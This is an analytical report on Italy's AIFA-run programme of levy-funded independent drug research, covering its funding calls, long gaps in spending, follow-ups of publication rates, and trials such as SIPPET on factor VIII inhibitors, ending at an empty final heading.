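AIFA's board chooses the subjects and budget for each call. In January 2025, for example, it decided on a call worth about €20 million for research on antimicrobial resistance and precision medicine, which matches treatments to patients' individual characteristics. Researchers at Italian institutions can then propose studies with no commercial purpose. The institutions named in the law include universities, regions and the IRCCS, a group of public and private hospitals that the state recognises as research institutes.

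AIFA says it supports four kinds of study: comparisons between medicines, studies of rare diseases and orphan drugs, work on how best to prescribe and combine treatments, and studies of safety and information. A trial comparing six months of tablets with twelve would fit the third kind. But it would also have to fit the subjects of that year's calls, and it would not clearly have fitted either of the 2025 calls.

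An outside commission scores the proposals, and AIFA approves a ranking and funds the top projects. Using outsiders makes sense because AIFA has a stake in the results, even though it has no product to sell. It negotiates drug prices with manufacturers under the same article that created the levy, and that article also caps public spending on medicines, so the agency gains when a trial shows that a shorter course or a cheaper drug is good enough. The commission limits AIFA's influence over which proposals win, although the board still chooses the subjects.

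The winning institution signs a contract and becomes the study's sponsor. AIFA pays in instalments as the study reaches agreed stages, and the institution has to refund money if the study stops. Suppose a hospital wins €900,000 for a three-year trial, but recruits patients half as fast as planned. The next instalment arrives late, while the hospital still has to pay its research nurses every month. If it stops the trial, it may have to return money it has already spent on their wages.

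These rules protect the fund from paying for trials that never finish. They also put much of the risk on the hospital, which may find it safer to propose a small study that is sure to recruit enough patients than a large one that could settle an important question. Unlike a company, a university department usually can't absorb the loss when a trial fails. Milestone payments also explain some of the low spending, because a six-year trial spreads its costs over six years of accounts, but they don't explain why tens of millions of euros had no call assigned to them.

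### From yearly calls to long gaps

Between 2005 and 2007 AIFA funded 151 studies for about €78 million, an average of roughly €517,000 each, which is enough for a modest trial or an observational study. With that amount, a comparative trial that needs 3,300 patients in each group would have had less than €80 per patient.

AIFA opened further calls in 2008, 2010 and 2012, but did not finalise the 2012 call until March 2016. Calls for 2016, 2017 and 2018 followed, bringing the total to 282 studies funded in nine calls. The programme funded about 50 studies per call in 2005–2007 and an average of about 22 per call after that.

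A wait of almost four years between a call and the funding decision can make a trial pointless. The patent on the tablet in the earlier example has five years to run. If researchers waited four years for a decision and then spent three years on the trial, the answer would come two years after the patent expired. Patients could still benefit from a shorter course, but the health service would have missed all the savings at the patented price. Doctors may also have moved to a newer drug by then, which would make the comparison irrelevant.

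The early studies also took a long time to finish. AIFA used to record the projects funded with 2005–2007 money as assets, in case they produced something with commercial value. By 2023 all of them had ended without doing so, and AIFA wrote their value down to zero. This is expected for research whose results are a public good, and it doesn't show whether the studies were useful to doctors. The accounts still show unspent balances from the next calls of €319,000 for 2008 and €898,000 for 2009, neither of which changed in 2025.

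The regular calls stopped after 2018, but AIFA still funded some research. In January 2021 its board approved a call for research on monoclonal antibodies against COVID-19, and four hospitals shared €2.77 million. The money came from a separate fund for agreements and scientific projects. At the end of 2025 about €1.62 million of it was still unspent. AIFA also reserved about €700,000 for two studies of COVID-19 vaccination, one in care homes and one in dialysis patients.

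The next entry in the accounts is for 2023 calls for research on cancer and on diseases of the heart and the blood vessels of the brain. These calls had €10.5 million at the start of 2025, and AIFA booked only €172,000 of spending on them that year.

The rare-disease call of 2025 drew 100 proposals. On 15 June 2026 AIFA (2026) approved a ranking with 19 winners, which will share €17,554,208, an average of about €924,000 each. The call covers the development of drug treatments for rare diseases, including new uses for existing medicines, and the development of orphan drugs made from blood plasma. Both kinds of work can include laboratory research as well as trials in patients.

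The part of the call on new uses addresses the lack of trials of old, cheap drugs. The rest is closer to the rare-disease research that companies already do, though an independent team may still choose diseases that companies have passed over. But neither part is meant for comparing established treatments, the kind of research that the 2003 law puts first.

The budget probably determined how many projects won. The nineteen winners left only about €246,000 of the €17.8 million, much less than an average grant. The shortage was at least partly AIFA's own choice, because it still had €31.4 million of rare-disease money in reserve, enough for about 34 more projects of average size. AIFA may have wanted to save this money for later calls, or the commission may have thought less of the remaining proposals.

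The second 2025 call has moved more slowly. The board agreed on it in January 2025, and in June 2026 AIFA described it as still going through validation. Its €20 million comes from the research share of the 5%. Most of that sum was money in the pool that had not been assigned to any call, and AIFA took the rest from money it had reserved for calls between 2012 and 2018.

AIFA can't fund two calls of this size every year from its current income. At the 2025 rates, research receives about €18.6 million of new money a year, made up of €5 million from the 5% and €13.6 million from the extra 2%. This would pay for 20 grants of €924,000, but about 15 would have to be for rare diseases. The reserves could pay for more in the first few years.

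### Why the money sat unused

A lack of money does not explain the gap after 2018, because AIFA had tens of millions of euros that it could legally spend only on research. Limits on public spending are not a convincing explanation either, because AIFA itself cites finance ministry notes from 2010 and 2020 under which certain spending limits do not apply to its earmarked programmes.

The pandemic is a better explanation, but only for part of the period. Regulators and hospitals were busy with it in 2020 and 2021, and AIFA did pay for COVID-19 research then. It can't explain why the 2012 call was handled slowly or why money was still unspent in 2024.

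The pharmacovigilance money was held up because the law requires AIFA to act together with the regions, and the two sides did not agree on how to use the €58.5 million for 2018–2022 until April 2024. AIFA paid 12 regions their shares for 2018 and 2019 only in 2025. Regions may also take part in research calls, but AIFA can open one without their agreement, so the agency bears most of the responsibility for the gaps.

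AIFA may not have had enough staff to run the calls. Its revised budget for 2025 provided for 664 people, and at the end of the year it had 619, including 38 on loan from other public bodies. These totals do not show how many people work on research calls, which need a small group of specialists to write the rules, organise the scoring and follow dozens of contracts for years. A lack of money would hardly explain a shortage of these specialists, since the levy already pays for staff and AIFA ended 2025 with a surplus of €37.6 million from its other activities.

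Its leaders' priorities may have mattered more. AIFA reorganised in 2024, when its president became its legal representative and two new directorates took over the administrative and scientific work. The president, Robert Nisticò, took office that April and named independent research among his aims in AIFA's report for the year. Nine months later the board approved the plan for the second 2025 call. The timing is consistent with the programme resuming because a leader made it a priority, although it could also reflect the end of a disruptive reorganisation. When AIFA announced the rare-disease winners, Nisticò called independent research "an integral part of AIFA's mission", but the announcement included no reason for the earlier wait.

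The 2003 law contains little to prevent another gap in calls. It sets a date for companies to pay, but none by which AIFA must open a call or spend the money. Leaving research funds unspent does not reduce the agency's surplus, and the companies that paid have no reason to press for trials that might hurt their sales. Researchers who would have applied notice when there is no call, but patients who would have benefited from a trial that was never run usually don't know it was possible.

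A deadline for spending would help, but its effect would depend on where the unspent money went. Delays would benefit the companies if the money returned to them, or the finance ministry if it went to the treasury. A safer rule would require AIFA to open a call every year and put a fixed share of the levy into it, just as the law already sets aside a fixed share for orphan drugs. This would fund some weaker projects in years with few good proposals, so AIFA would need permission to carry part of the money over. The law could limit that to a year or two, far less time than some of the current balance has gone unspent.

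## What follow-up and registry data show about the Italian programme

AIFA's accounts record what the agency paid researchers, but not whether they finished their projects or what they found. Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016) went back to the programme's first rare-disease grants and looked for the results. Their paper, *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, appears to be the only detailed follow-up in a scientific journal.

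### The rare-disease projects of 2005–2007

Between 2005 and 2007 AIFA reserved part of each call for rare diseases and approved 64 projects worth €13.7 million. Two never reached a signed contract, which left 62. Of these, 39 were randomised trials, 22 against an active treatment and 17 against placebo or no treatment. The other 23 trials had no control group.

The authors followed each project from the date AIFA and the researcher's institution signed the contract until 30 November 2015. They searched PubMed, a large index of medical journals, for the lead researcher's name and words from the project's title, and checked whether each paper named AIFA as a funder. A few papers mentioned no funder, and the authors accepted these if the researcher, title and content all matched. In one case they relied on a researcher's statement that the final paper had just been submitted to a journal.

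The follow-up found a publication for 39 of the 62 projects (63%). The 62 projects included 39 randomised trials, of which only 21 had published. The median time from contract to publication was 74 months, just over six years.

These rare-disease projects were 42% of those AIFA funded in the three years but received only about 18% of the money. They averaged €214,000 each, compared with about €740,000 for projects in the other areas. The follow-up therefore covers the cheaper projects, and its results may not hold for the larger trials in common diseases.

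### Why 63% becomes 77%

Traversa and colleagues also give a higher figure, a 77% cumulative probability of publication at nine years. It is higher because it accounts for the shorter time that later projects had to publish. By the cut-off, 16 of the 20 projects from the 2005 call had published, compared with 15 of 23 from 2006 and 8 of 19 from 2007.

The authors corrected for this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which builds up the probability month by month. Suppose that at the start of month $t$ there are $n_t$ projects that have not yet published and whose clocks are still running, and that $d_t$ of them publish during the month. The probability of having published by month $T$ is then

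$$1 - \prod_{t \le T}\left(1 - \frac{d_t}{n_t}\right).$$

An invented example with ten projects shows the effect. Five have been followed for nine years and five for only six. Two projects in each group publish within six years, and two of the three older projects still unpublished then publish in the next three years. The simple share published is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The nine-year estimate starts from the 60% of all projects that were unpublished at six years. Only a third of the older projects in that position were still unpublished at nine years, so the estimated share published is $1 - 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 80\%$.

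The 77% estimate assumes that the newer projects will publish at the same pace as the older ones. Pace did not differ significantly between the three calls, but with about 20 projects in each, only a large difference would have shown up. The end of the curve also depends on the 2005 projects, the only ones that had been running for the full nine years, and 77% is close to that call's 80%. It is safer to say that 63% had published and that more probably would. At least one did soon after the cut-off, when *The Lancet* published a trial in juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare muscle and skin disease.

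### How the rate compares with other trials

Traversa and colleagues say the publication rate they found is in the upper range of those reported by similar surveys. The surveys they cite include one by Kasenda and colleagues of trials approved by ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, and one by Ross and colleagues of NIH-funded trials.

| Group of trials | Which trials count | Time allowed | Published |
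|---|---|---|---|
| AIFA rare-disease projects | All with a signed contract | Up to 9 years from contract | 63% |
| AIFA rare-disease projects, randomised only | All with a signed contract | Up to 9 years from contract | 54% |
| Ethics committee approvals | All approved, even if they never started | Median of 11.6 years | 59% |
| NIH-funded trials | Only those that reported finishing | Median of 51 months after finishing | 68% |

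The 59% is a share of all trials, including the 5% that never started. Counting AIFA's two unsigned projects as well lowers its rate to 39 of 64, or 61%. But the trials in Kasenda's survey were all randomised, and only 54% of AIFA's 39 randomised trials had been published, though they had had less time. The margin of error on that 54% is about 16 percentage points either way, so the data can't show whether AIFA's randomised trials did better or worse than those in the survey.

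The NIH figure leaves out abandoned trials. If a hospital gives up after a year because it can't find patients, its trial lowers AIFA's rate but would be excluded from the NIH one. The NIH rate should therefore be higher even if the two programmes worked equally well.

The unpublished trials matter more than the overall rate suggests because a larger share of the randomised trials had produced no paper (18 of 39, against 5 of the 23 trials without a control group). By late 2015, half of the 22 trials against an active treatment had been published, so the early rare-disease calls had yielded 11 published trials of this kind in ten years. In some of the unpublished trials, patients were still being followed. One trial in a rare adrenal cancer, for example, needed four years to recruit patients and two more to follow them.

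### What the papers concluded

Traversa and colleagues sorted the 39 papers by what they could mean for patients. They called 4 "potentially breakthrough", meaning the result might transform the outlook for a disease or show one option to be drastically better than another. Another 12 were conclusive, with 6 confirming a treatment already in use and 6 finding against one. The remaining 23 were proofs of concept, with encouraging results that need a further trial.

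Sixteen papers therefore gave doctors a fairly firm answer. That is 41% of the papers but only 26% of the 62 projects, and approved funding came to roughly €860,000 per answer. The programme was not solely responsible for all sixteen, because Telethon, an Italian charity, was already paying for one of the four potential breakthroughs.

The small size of the studies helps explain why so many were proofs of concept. The median project planned for 60 patients. By the rule of thumb for sample size, a randomised trial with 30 patients in each group can reliably detect only a difference of about 37 percentage points, such as a fall in relapses from 68% to 32%, and few drugs beat an existing treatment by that much. But registered rare-disease trials worldwide were even smaller, with a median of 29 participants, and only 36% were randomised, compared with 63% of AIFA's.

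The grading is the weakest part of the study because it relied on each paper's own conclusions. The researchers who wrote them had spent years on the project and had reason to stress its importance, though the six unfavourable results suggest that not all of them did. A published conclusion also does not show that treatment changed, and Traversa and colleagues identify only one explicit regulatory decision that followed, when AIFA made a low-dose regimen available through the health service.

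They also report that the papers appeared in journals with a median impact factor of 5.4, while papers from Italy's National Institute of Health averaged 3.9. An impact factor is the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles, so it measures the journal, not the trial. The comparison also favours the trials, because the institute's figure covers everything it publishes and clinical trials tend to go to widely cited journals.

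Nobody followed similar projects that did not receive the money. Some researchers might have found another funder, and some of the money might have done more good in another disease. Traversa and colleagues think it unlikely that companies would have run many of these studies. This is plausible for old drugs and very rare diseases, but their data don't test it.

AIFA could measure how much a grant increases the chance of a trial, which is the effect a levy is supposed to have, by comparing proposals just above and just below the funding line. Reviewers score every proposal, and in the 2016 call AIFA received 343 and funded 40 (AIFA, 2017). The projects just below the line were probably almost as good as those just above it. If researchers in places 41 to 60 had completed half as many trials as those in places 21 to 40, the grants would be the most likely explanation.

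### The dispute over wasted money

The second follow-up covers more projects in less detail. In March 2015, GIMBE, an Italian foundation for evidence-based medicine, asked how many of the 207 projects AIFA funded from 2005 to 2009 had published results, and how many had stalled or stopped (GIMBE, 2015). It then worked with AIFA to find out. The trade journalist Cristina Tognaccini reported the preliminary results in *La ricerca indipendente?* (2016).

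Of the 207 projects, researchers had completed 124, were still working on 36, had stopped 44 early and had never started 3. They had published 102 studies in full, which is 49% of all the projects and 82% of the completed ones. The 82% is more comparable with the NIH's 68%, since both exclude trials that researchers didn't complete. AIFA's programme seems to have lost more studies because they stopped early or never started than because researchers didn't publish them in full, as happened with 22 completed studies.

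The studies that stopped early had received €9.57 million, and the completed but unpublished ones €4.66 million. GIMBE's president, Nino Cartabellotta, called the first sum waste and the second potential waste, meaning that the money had produced no results for the scientific community. Traversa and colleagues disagreed about the stopped studies, arguing that the staged payments and the duty to refund prevented any waste of public money.

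Payment in stages seems to have limited the loss without preventing it. Studies that stopped early had received about €217,000 on average, less than half the average grant of €517,000 in the first three years. Unspent money may have been returned later, but the money spent on nurses and tests had not produced a result. The largest identified cause was a shortage of patients, which accounted for €3.4 million. Another €1.3 million went to studies that could not obtain the drug or the placebo, and €0.5 million to studies whose question had become obsolete.

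Some of these losses are normal, because a fund that rejected every trial that might fail to recruit would have to avoid rare diseases. But a hospital should be able to find out before it wins a grant whether it can get a placebo.

GIMBE also found that studies started an average of 515 days after AIFA approved their grants. Traversa and colleagues counted their 74 months from the contract, so the time from award to publication could be up to a year and a half longer.

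Only a quarter of the 207 projects were listed in a public register. AIFA replied that trials had to be in the European and Italian databases, and that researchers were responsible for entering them elsewhere. But without a public entry, many levy-funded studies could be suspected of changing their main outcome, just as company trials could.

Both follow-ups come from people with a stake in the argument. According to Tognaccini, Traversa managed the programme during the period when GIMBE found problems. Traversa was also one of the two authors who decided which papers matched which projects. GIMBE supports an international campaign against waste in research, and its figures were preliminary. But the counts in the two follow-ups are compatible, and Cartabellotta himself said that the programme had produced important studies and should continue.

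### Nothing comparable after 2009

There seems to be no published follow-up of the calls for 2012, 2016, 2017 and 2018, which together funded about 75 studies. De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues (2026), in *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)*, count 111 studies of rare diseases or rare cancers among the 282 that the programme had supported by 2018, at a cost of €43.5 million. The authors include staff of AIFA's clinical trials office, but they still describe the programme's achievements using the publication rates for the 62 projects of 2005–2007.

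AIFA publishes lists of winners. For the 2016 call, AIFA (2018) named each lead researcher, institution, study and budget, including €680,500 for a comparison of the antidepressant vortioxetine with an older class of drugs in elderly patients. An outsider can use such a list to search for results one study at a time, as Traversa and colleagues did.

The agency should find this easier than anyone else, because its payment records should show which studies have published. Since the 2012 call, its contracts have made the last instalment depend on publication in a scientific journal. Enough time has also passed to check the 2016 projects, which AIFA approved in September 2017. That is about as long ago as the longest follow-up available to Traversa and colleagues.

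### Trial counts and the levy

Registries cover the later years, but they measure something different. AIFA can use the applications it receives to count how many trials non-commercial sponsors propose each year. De Paola and colleagues did this for rare diseases from January 2022 to May 2026, and concluded that non-commercial research had undergone a "progressive structural contraction".

| Year of application | Non-commercial rare-disease trials | Commercial rare-disease trials |
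|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26 | 232 |
| 2023 | 26 | 177 |
| 2024 | 25 | 176 |
| 2025 | 24 | 193 |
| January–May 2026 | 7 | 83 |

The fall from 26 to 24 over four full years is too small to support that phrase. The lower figure for 2026 covers only five months, which would bring 10 trials on average at the 2025 rate. If applications arrived at random at that rate, there would be 7 or fewer about 22% of the time. The paper reports no statistical tests and warns against reading much into a partial year.

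AboutPharma reported a much steeper fall for 2024, from 34 trials to 12, but its figures are for trials that AIFA authorised, while De Paola and colleagues count applications by the year they arrived. A trial submitted in November and authorised in February would appear under different years in the two counts, which probably explains much of the difference. The numbers are so small that a few such trials can make a large fall appear or disappear.

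Non-commercial sponsors still run mostly proof-of-concept trials, as they did in the levy's first years. Of their 108 rare-disease trials in the registry, 71 were in phase II, where researchers look for early signs that a drug works, and only 19 were in phase III. Companies ran the other 409 phase III trials.

Across all diseases, applications for non-commercial trials rose from 124 in 2022 to 154 in 2025. When the 2025 rare-disease call closed, however, AIFA's president, Robert Nisticò, said that non-profit studies were declining worldwide and in Italy, probably for lack of money (AIFA, 2025). Authorisations of non-profit trials had indeed slipped the year before. The levy can explain little of either change, because hardly any new trials started with levy money in those years.

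Earlier figures are also hard to interpret. Tognaccini reports that the number of non-profit trials fell by 38% between 2008 and 2012 and links this to the shrinking calls. The number then grew by 5% in 2014, as AIFA noted when it announced the winners of the 2012 call, although the agency had awarded no new grants in the meantime. AIFA's *21 Rapporto OsSC 2024* (2024) attributes the long-term trends mainly to competition from Asia and Latin America, Europe's complicated rules and pressure on public budgets.

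Refusals by the regulator, AIFA, probably don't explain why non-commercial sponsors run so few trials, at least in phase I, where researchers usually test a drug's safety and dose. In *Tracking a decade of phase I clinical trials in Italy*, De Paola, Del Bono and colleagues found that these sponsors submitted only 99 of the 1,051 phase I trials submitted between 2015 and January 2025. AIFA authorised 87% of those 99 trials and 90% of the commercial ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

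The 2025 rare-disease call is a better test because it has 19 winners, and non-commercial sponsors have been proposing only about 25 rare-disease trials a year. If most of the winners run trials, that number should rise noticeably in 2027 or 2028. If it doesn't, the grants may have funded laboratory work, or trials that researchers would have run anyway.

### Results that Italian sponsors did not post

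EU rules require sponsors to post a trial's results within a year of its end, whether or not a journal has accepted a paper. *Italian regulator AIFA urged to take action over 577 missing clinical trial* (Bruckner, 2021) reports that 22 major Italian institutions had posted results for 5 of their 1,155 trials by January 2021, though results for many of these trials were not yet due. Bruckner, who founded the campaign group TranspariMED, estimated that major Italian sponsors were missing results for 577 trials. Three hospitals accounted for 200 of these.

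Some of those results were probably in journals. Traversa and colleagues looked for papers and Bruckner looked for registry entries, so a hospital could have published its results without posting any in the registry. Bruckner's figures also don't separate levy-funded trials from the rest, but they do cover the kind of institution that competes for AIFA's grants. Among the 27 largest trial sponsors in Italy, the only two that fully complied were drug companies, Chiesi and Italfarmaco. Independent sponsors have no product to protect, but they may lack an office responsible for posting results.

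The problem is fairly easy to fix. The Mario Negri Institute uploaded most of its missing results in 2020 and reached a reporting rate of over 88%. Bruckner wanted AIFA to enforce the law and the government to cut off research funding to institutions that broke it. For levy-funded trials, AIFA could take the milder step of withholding the last instalment until the results are in the registry as well as in a journal. Posting would then no longer have to wait for a journal to accept the paper, which matters most for small trials and trials with disappointing results, because journals are slow to accept them.

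## What individual levy-funded trials found and what changed afterwards

Traversa and colleagues' follow-up of the rare-disease calls described four studies as potential breakthroughs. Three were randomised trials, and the fourth tested a gene therapy without a control group. A smaller study led the Italian health service to change what it pays for, and another trial was published in *The Lancet* just after the follow-up ended. One of these six studies, a haemophilia trial called SIPPET, led to a dispute that reached the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator.

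### Comparing treatments that doctors already used

People with polycythaemia vera make too many red blood cells, which thickens the blood and can cause fatal clots. Doctors draw off blood and prescribe drugs that slow the bone marrow, and they judge the effect by the haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. They did not know how low it needed to be. A lower target means more bloodletting and medication, so it is only worth pursuing if it prevents clots. No company had much reason to find out, because the trial would compare two targets and neither result would favour a product.

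Tiziano Barbui coordinated a trial that randomly assigned 365 patients to a target haematocrit of either below 45% or 45% to 50%. Patients with the higher target died of cardiovascular causes or had a major clot at almost four times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 3.91, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 10.53).

This interval is wide because few patients had such an event. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the numbers of events in the two groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly

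$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{e_1} + \frac{1}{e_2}}.$$

The reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.51, which corresponds to about 5 events in one group and 19 in the other if events split roughly four to one. The lower target very probably protects patients. Even the bottom of the interval is a 45% difference in rates, though the true benefit could be much smaller than fourfold. Treatment guidelines now generally recommend a haematocrit below 45%. Doctors could adopt the target without waiting for regulatory approval or for AIFA to negotiate a price.

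The second trial enrolled 252 patients aged 40 to 65 with acute myeloid leukaemia who were about to receive a transplant of blood-forming cells. Doctors first destroy the patient's own bone marrow, usually with the drugs busulfan and cyclophosphamide, but this treatment kills some patients. Rambaldi and colleagues randomly assigned patients to the usual pair or to busulfan with fludarabine. After a year, 17.2% of the first group and 7.9% of the second had died of something other than a relapse, a difference of about one death for every 11 patients. They concluded that busulfan with fludarabine should be the standard treatment for older patients.

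That conclusion needs some caution. By the rule of thumb for sample size, a trial needs about 200 patients per group to detect a difference this large reliably, and this one had about 126. It would have found a real difference of 9.3 percentage points statistically significant only about 60% of the time. Trials this small that reach significance tend to exaggerate the benefit. The measure also excludes deaths from relapsed leukaemia, so a gentler treatment could look better on it even if it allowed more relapses.

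The trial that just missed the follow-up, which AIFA funded in 2006, tested treatments for juvenile dermatomyositis. Researchers gave newly diagnosed children the steroid prednisone alone or with another old drug, ciclosporin or methotrexate. Prednisone worked better with either drug than alone. Companies had little to gain from this result, and children's doctors waited about ten years for it.

### A lower dose that the health service agreed to cover

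Hepatitis C sometimes leads to mixed cryoglobulinaemia, in which abnormal antibodies inflame the blood vessels. Doctors treat stubborn cases with rituximab, which destroys the immune cells responsible for those antibodies. An AIFA-funded study gave patients a low dose of the drug. Traversa and colleagues report that the results led AIFA to let the health service provide that dose to everyone with the condition.

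As with the six-month course of tablets, the manufacturer had little reason to fund such a study. The health service saves money if patients were already getting full doses at public expense, but spends more if they were getting no rituximab.

The study had no control group, so it could not show whether the low dose worked as well as a full one. Italian law sometimes accepts this level of evidence. AIFA's *Informativa su farmaci orfani e relativi effetti della Legge di bilancio 2019* explains that a 1996 law allows the health service to pay for a medicine outside its authorised uses once phase II results are available. Universities, scientific societies and patients' associations can ask AIFA to add a medicine to the list. A small independent trial can therefore change coverage within Italy without a company applying, which makes such trials more useful than their size suggests. It also means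 AIFA may judge the results of a study it paid for.

### A gene therapy that went to a company and came back

Children with ADA deficiency lack an enzyme that their immune cells need, so they can die of ordinary infections. Doctors can inject the enzyme or transplant cells from a matching donor. In the gene therapy, they take the child's own blood-forming cells, add a working copy of the gene for the enzyme and return the cells to the child.

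The charity Telethon was already paying for this research, and AIFA's money let more patients take part. After four years all ten patients were alive, and eight no longer needed the enzyme. The lack of a control group matters less here than in the rituximab study, because patients with such a severe deficiency do not recover on their own. But the study could not show how the therapy compared with a transplant from a good donor, and ten patients are too few to reveal a rare side effect.

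Telethon then made an agreement with GlaxoSmithKline to develop and sell the treatment, which won European approval in 2016 as Strimvelis. One accredited private hospital supplied it for all of Italy, and AIFA recorded two patients treated there in 2017. GlaxoSmithKline passed the product to a smaller company, Orchard Therapeutics, in 2018, and Telethon took over the marketing authorisation in 2023.

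Companies took over the treatment that independent research had produced, but they did not keep it. Despite its scientific success, a therapy with a couple of patients a year in its home country can hardly cover the cost of a specialised manufacturing process. A levy that pays only for research does not solve this problem. As far as AIFA's accounts show, the fund did not share in the proceeds either, because the agency wrote the value of all its 2005–2007 projects down to zero.

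### SIPPET: which factor VIII to give a child first

People with haemophilia A lack factor VIII, a protein that helps blood to clot, and in severe cases they bleed into their joints and muscles without injury. Companies either extract replacement factor VIII from donated blood plasma or grow genetically modified cells that produce it, in which case it is called recombinant. Around 2015, recombinant products made up about 80% of the factor VIII used in Italy.

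Some patients develop inhibitors, antibodies that stop the replacement factor VIII from working. Inhibitors usually appear within the first 50 days on which a child receives factor VIII. Researchers had suspected since the 1990s that recombinant products caused more inhibitors than products made from plasma. One possible reason is that plasma products usually contain von Willebrand factor, a protein that binds to factor VIII and may hide it from the immune system. Earlier studies had conflicting results, partly because doctors had chosen each child's product and may have chosen differently for children they thought were at high risk.

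SIPPET was the first randomised trial to compare how often plasma-derived and recombinant factor VIII lead to inhibitors, which are neutralising antibodies. Peyvandi, Mannucci and colleagues reported it in *A Randomized Trial of Factor VIII and Neutralizing Antibodies in Hemophilia A* (2016). At 42 hospitals, they recruited boys under six with severe haemophilia A and little or no earlier treatment. They randomly assigned 264 boys to one of the two products and analysed 251. They followed each child until he developed an inhibitor, had received factor VIII on 50 days or had spent three years in the trial.

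Inhibitors appeared in 29 of the 125 boys on plasma products and 47 of the 126 on recombinant ones. After allowing for boys with shorter follow-up, the researchers estimated the cumulative incidence at 26.8% and 44.5%. Treating six boys with a plasma product instead of a recombinant one would therefore prevent about one inhibitor. The hazard ratio for recombinant products compared with plasma products was 1.87 (confidence interval 1.17 to 2.96). The result was less certain for high-titre inhibitors, the strong ones that cause the most trouble. Their hazard ratio was 1.69, and its confidence interval of 0.96 to 2.98 just includes 1, or no difference.

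In later analyses of the same boys, the SIPPET investigators report that the gap between the products was widest in the first five days of treatment, when the hazard ratio was 3.14 (Peyvandi, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping hemophilia care*). The type of mutation also seemed to matter. Among boys whose mutation probably left them making a little factor VIII of their own, almost none developed inhibitors on plasma products, but 43% did on recombinant ones. These findings are weaker evidence than the main result because the investigators looked for the patterns after the trial, in subgroups of an already small group of patients.

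### Who paid for SIPPET

Traversa and colleagues include SIPPET among AIFA's funded projects, but it had other funders too. According to *SIPPET* (2016), a press release from LFB, a French maker of plasma products, the sponsor was the Angelo Bianchi Bonomi Foundation in Milan. The Italian Ministry of Health gave financial support, and Grifols, Kedrion and LFB itself gave grants with no conditions on how the researchers used the money. The release does not mention AIFA. LFB may have counted the agency's grant as the ministry's, since the ministry supervises AIFA, so the levy's share of the cost is unclear.

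All three companies sold plasma-derived factor VIII, and between them they made the four plasma products in the trial, so they had an obvious interest in the result. Their rivals, which dominated the Italian market with recombinant products, had no reason to pay for a trial that could only threaten their position. MDedge's *In hemophilia A, emicizumab cuts bleeding* reports that the researchers disclosed consulting, research funding and other ties to several companies, including these three.

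SIPPET still counts as formally independent because a foundation sponsored it. An unrestricted grant also gives a company no say over the protocol. But the trial lacked the protection of a pooled fund, because the three manufacturers could see what it would test before they contributed, and the investigators knew who had funded them.

The result may still be right. A blood test determines whether a child has an inhibitor, which leaves less room for researcher bias than a judgement about symptoms. Random assignment should also have spread the main risk factors evenly between the two groups, and the investigators reported that it did. But SIPPET is a poor example of levy money keeping commercial interests out of a trial.

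### What the European regulator objected to

About six weeks after the results appeared, the German authority responsible for blood products asked EMA to review all factor VIII medicines. EMA's safety committee questioned the investigators and the manufacturers. It accepted that SIPPET avoided many weaknesses of the earlier studies but had four main objections, set out in EMA's *Scientific conclusions*.

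The first was the mix of products. SIPPET compared two classes, but each class contains medicines made by different methods, and only 13 boys received a third-generation recombinant product, the newest type in the trial. EMA thought it unsafe to apply the result to products that few or none of the boys had received. Peyvandi and colleagues had partly anticipated this by repeating the analysis without the second-generation products that an earlier study had linked to more inhibitors. The hazard ratio hardly changed, at 1.98, though the confidence interval widened to between 0.99 and 3.97. That suggests the result did not depend on those products, but it is little evidence about the newest ones.

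The second objection was to the randomisation, which assigned boys in blocks of two, one to a plasma product and the other to a recombinant one. Everyone knew which product each boy was taking, so a doctor who had seen the first assignment in a pair could work out the second. A doctor who distrusted recombinant products could then have held back a boy with a family history of inhibitors until the next place was for plasma. However, doctors would have had to do this often to produce a gap of almost 18 percentage points, and the known risk factors were balanced between the groups. Larger blocks of varying size would have prevented the problem at almost no cost.

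EMA also objected that the trial stopped early and that its investigators had not published in advance which analysis would be the main one. Trials stopped because their results look good tend to overstate those results. SIPPET instead stopped after an observational study, RODIN, raised doubts about one recombinant product, and EMA accepted that this was unavoidable. But doctors in the trial could see how their own patients were doing, so stopping early may still have introduced some bias.

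The last objection was that European doctors usually give small children with haemophilia regular preventive doses, while many boys in SIPPET had other regimens, and the regimen may affect the risk.

In May 2017 the committee found no clear and consistent evidence of a difference between the classes. EMA's *Assessment report* (2017) shows that one company, LFB, asked it to reconsider. LFB had helped to pay for SIPPET and stood to gain from a verdict in favour of plasma products. The Bulgarian Drug Agency's *PRAC confirms its previous conclusion on risk of inhibitor development* records that the committee upheld its conclusion. A binding decision for the whole EU followed in November. In *Factor VIII medicines* (2017), EMA told doctors that the evidence did not justify any change in practice and that they should judge each product separately.

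SIPPET found a statistically significant difference between the two classes. EMA concluded that one imperfect trial did not outweigh a mixed set of other studies, which is not the same as finding the classes equally safe. Two of the larger comparisons with plasma products came out after EMA's review.

| Study | Children | Inhibitors with plasma products | Inhibitors with recombinant products |
|---|---|---|---|
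| CANAL (2007), observational | 316 | 21% | 29% |
| RODIN (2013), observational | 574 | 33.1% | 32.3% |
| SIPPET (2016), randomised | 251 | 26.8% | 44.5% |
| FranceCoag (2018), observational | 395 | 22.5% | 31.6% (Advate), 50.1% (Kogenate) |
| European and Canadian registries (2023), observational | 1,219 | 19.7% | 26.9% |

Peyvandi and colleagues collected these figures for their 2026 review. The figures use somewhat different definitions and periods, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. All of the five studies except RODIN favour plasma products. CANAL's difference was not statistically significant, but its interval was wide enough to include an effect as large as SIPPET's.

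The French data also support EMA's main point. Children on Kogenate developed inhibitors at roughly 1.9 times the rate of children on Advate, another recombinant product, so the gap within the recombinant class was as large as the gap SIPPET found between recombinant and plasma products. The difference between Advate and the plasma product was not statistically significant. The registries cover ordinary European care, which partly answers the objection about treatment patterns, but doctors may have given the two classes to different kinds of children.

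Overall, the evidence suggests that plasma products probably cause fewer inhibitors than the older recombinant ones, though by a smaller margin than SIPPET found. Nobody has run a randomised comparison for the newest products.

### What doctors did

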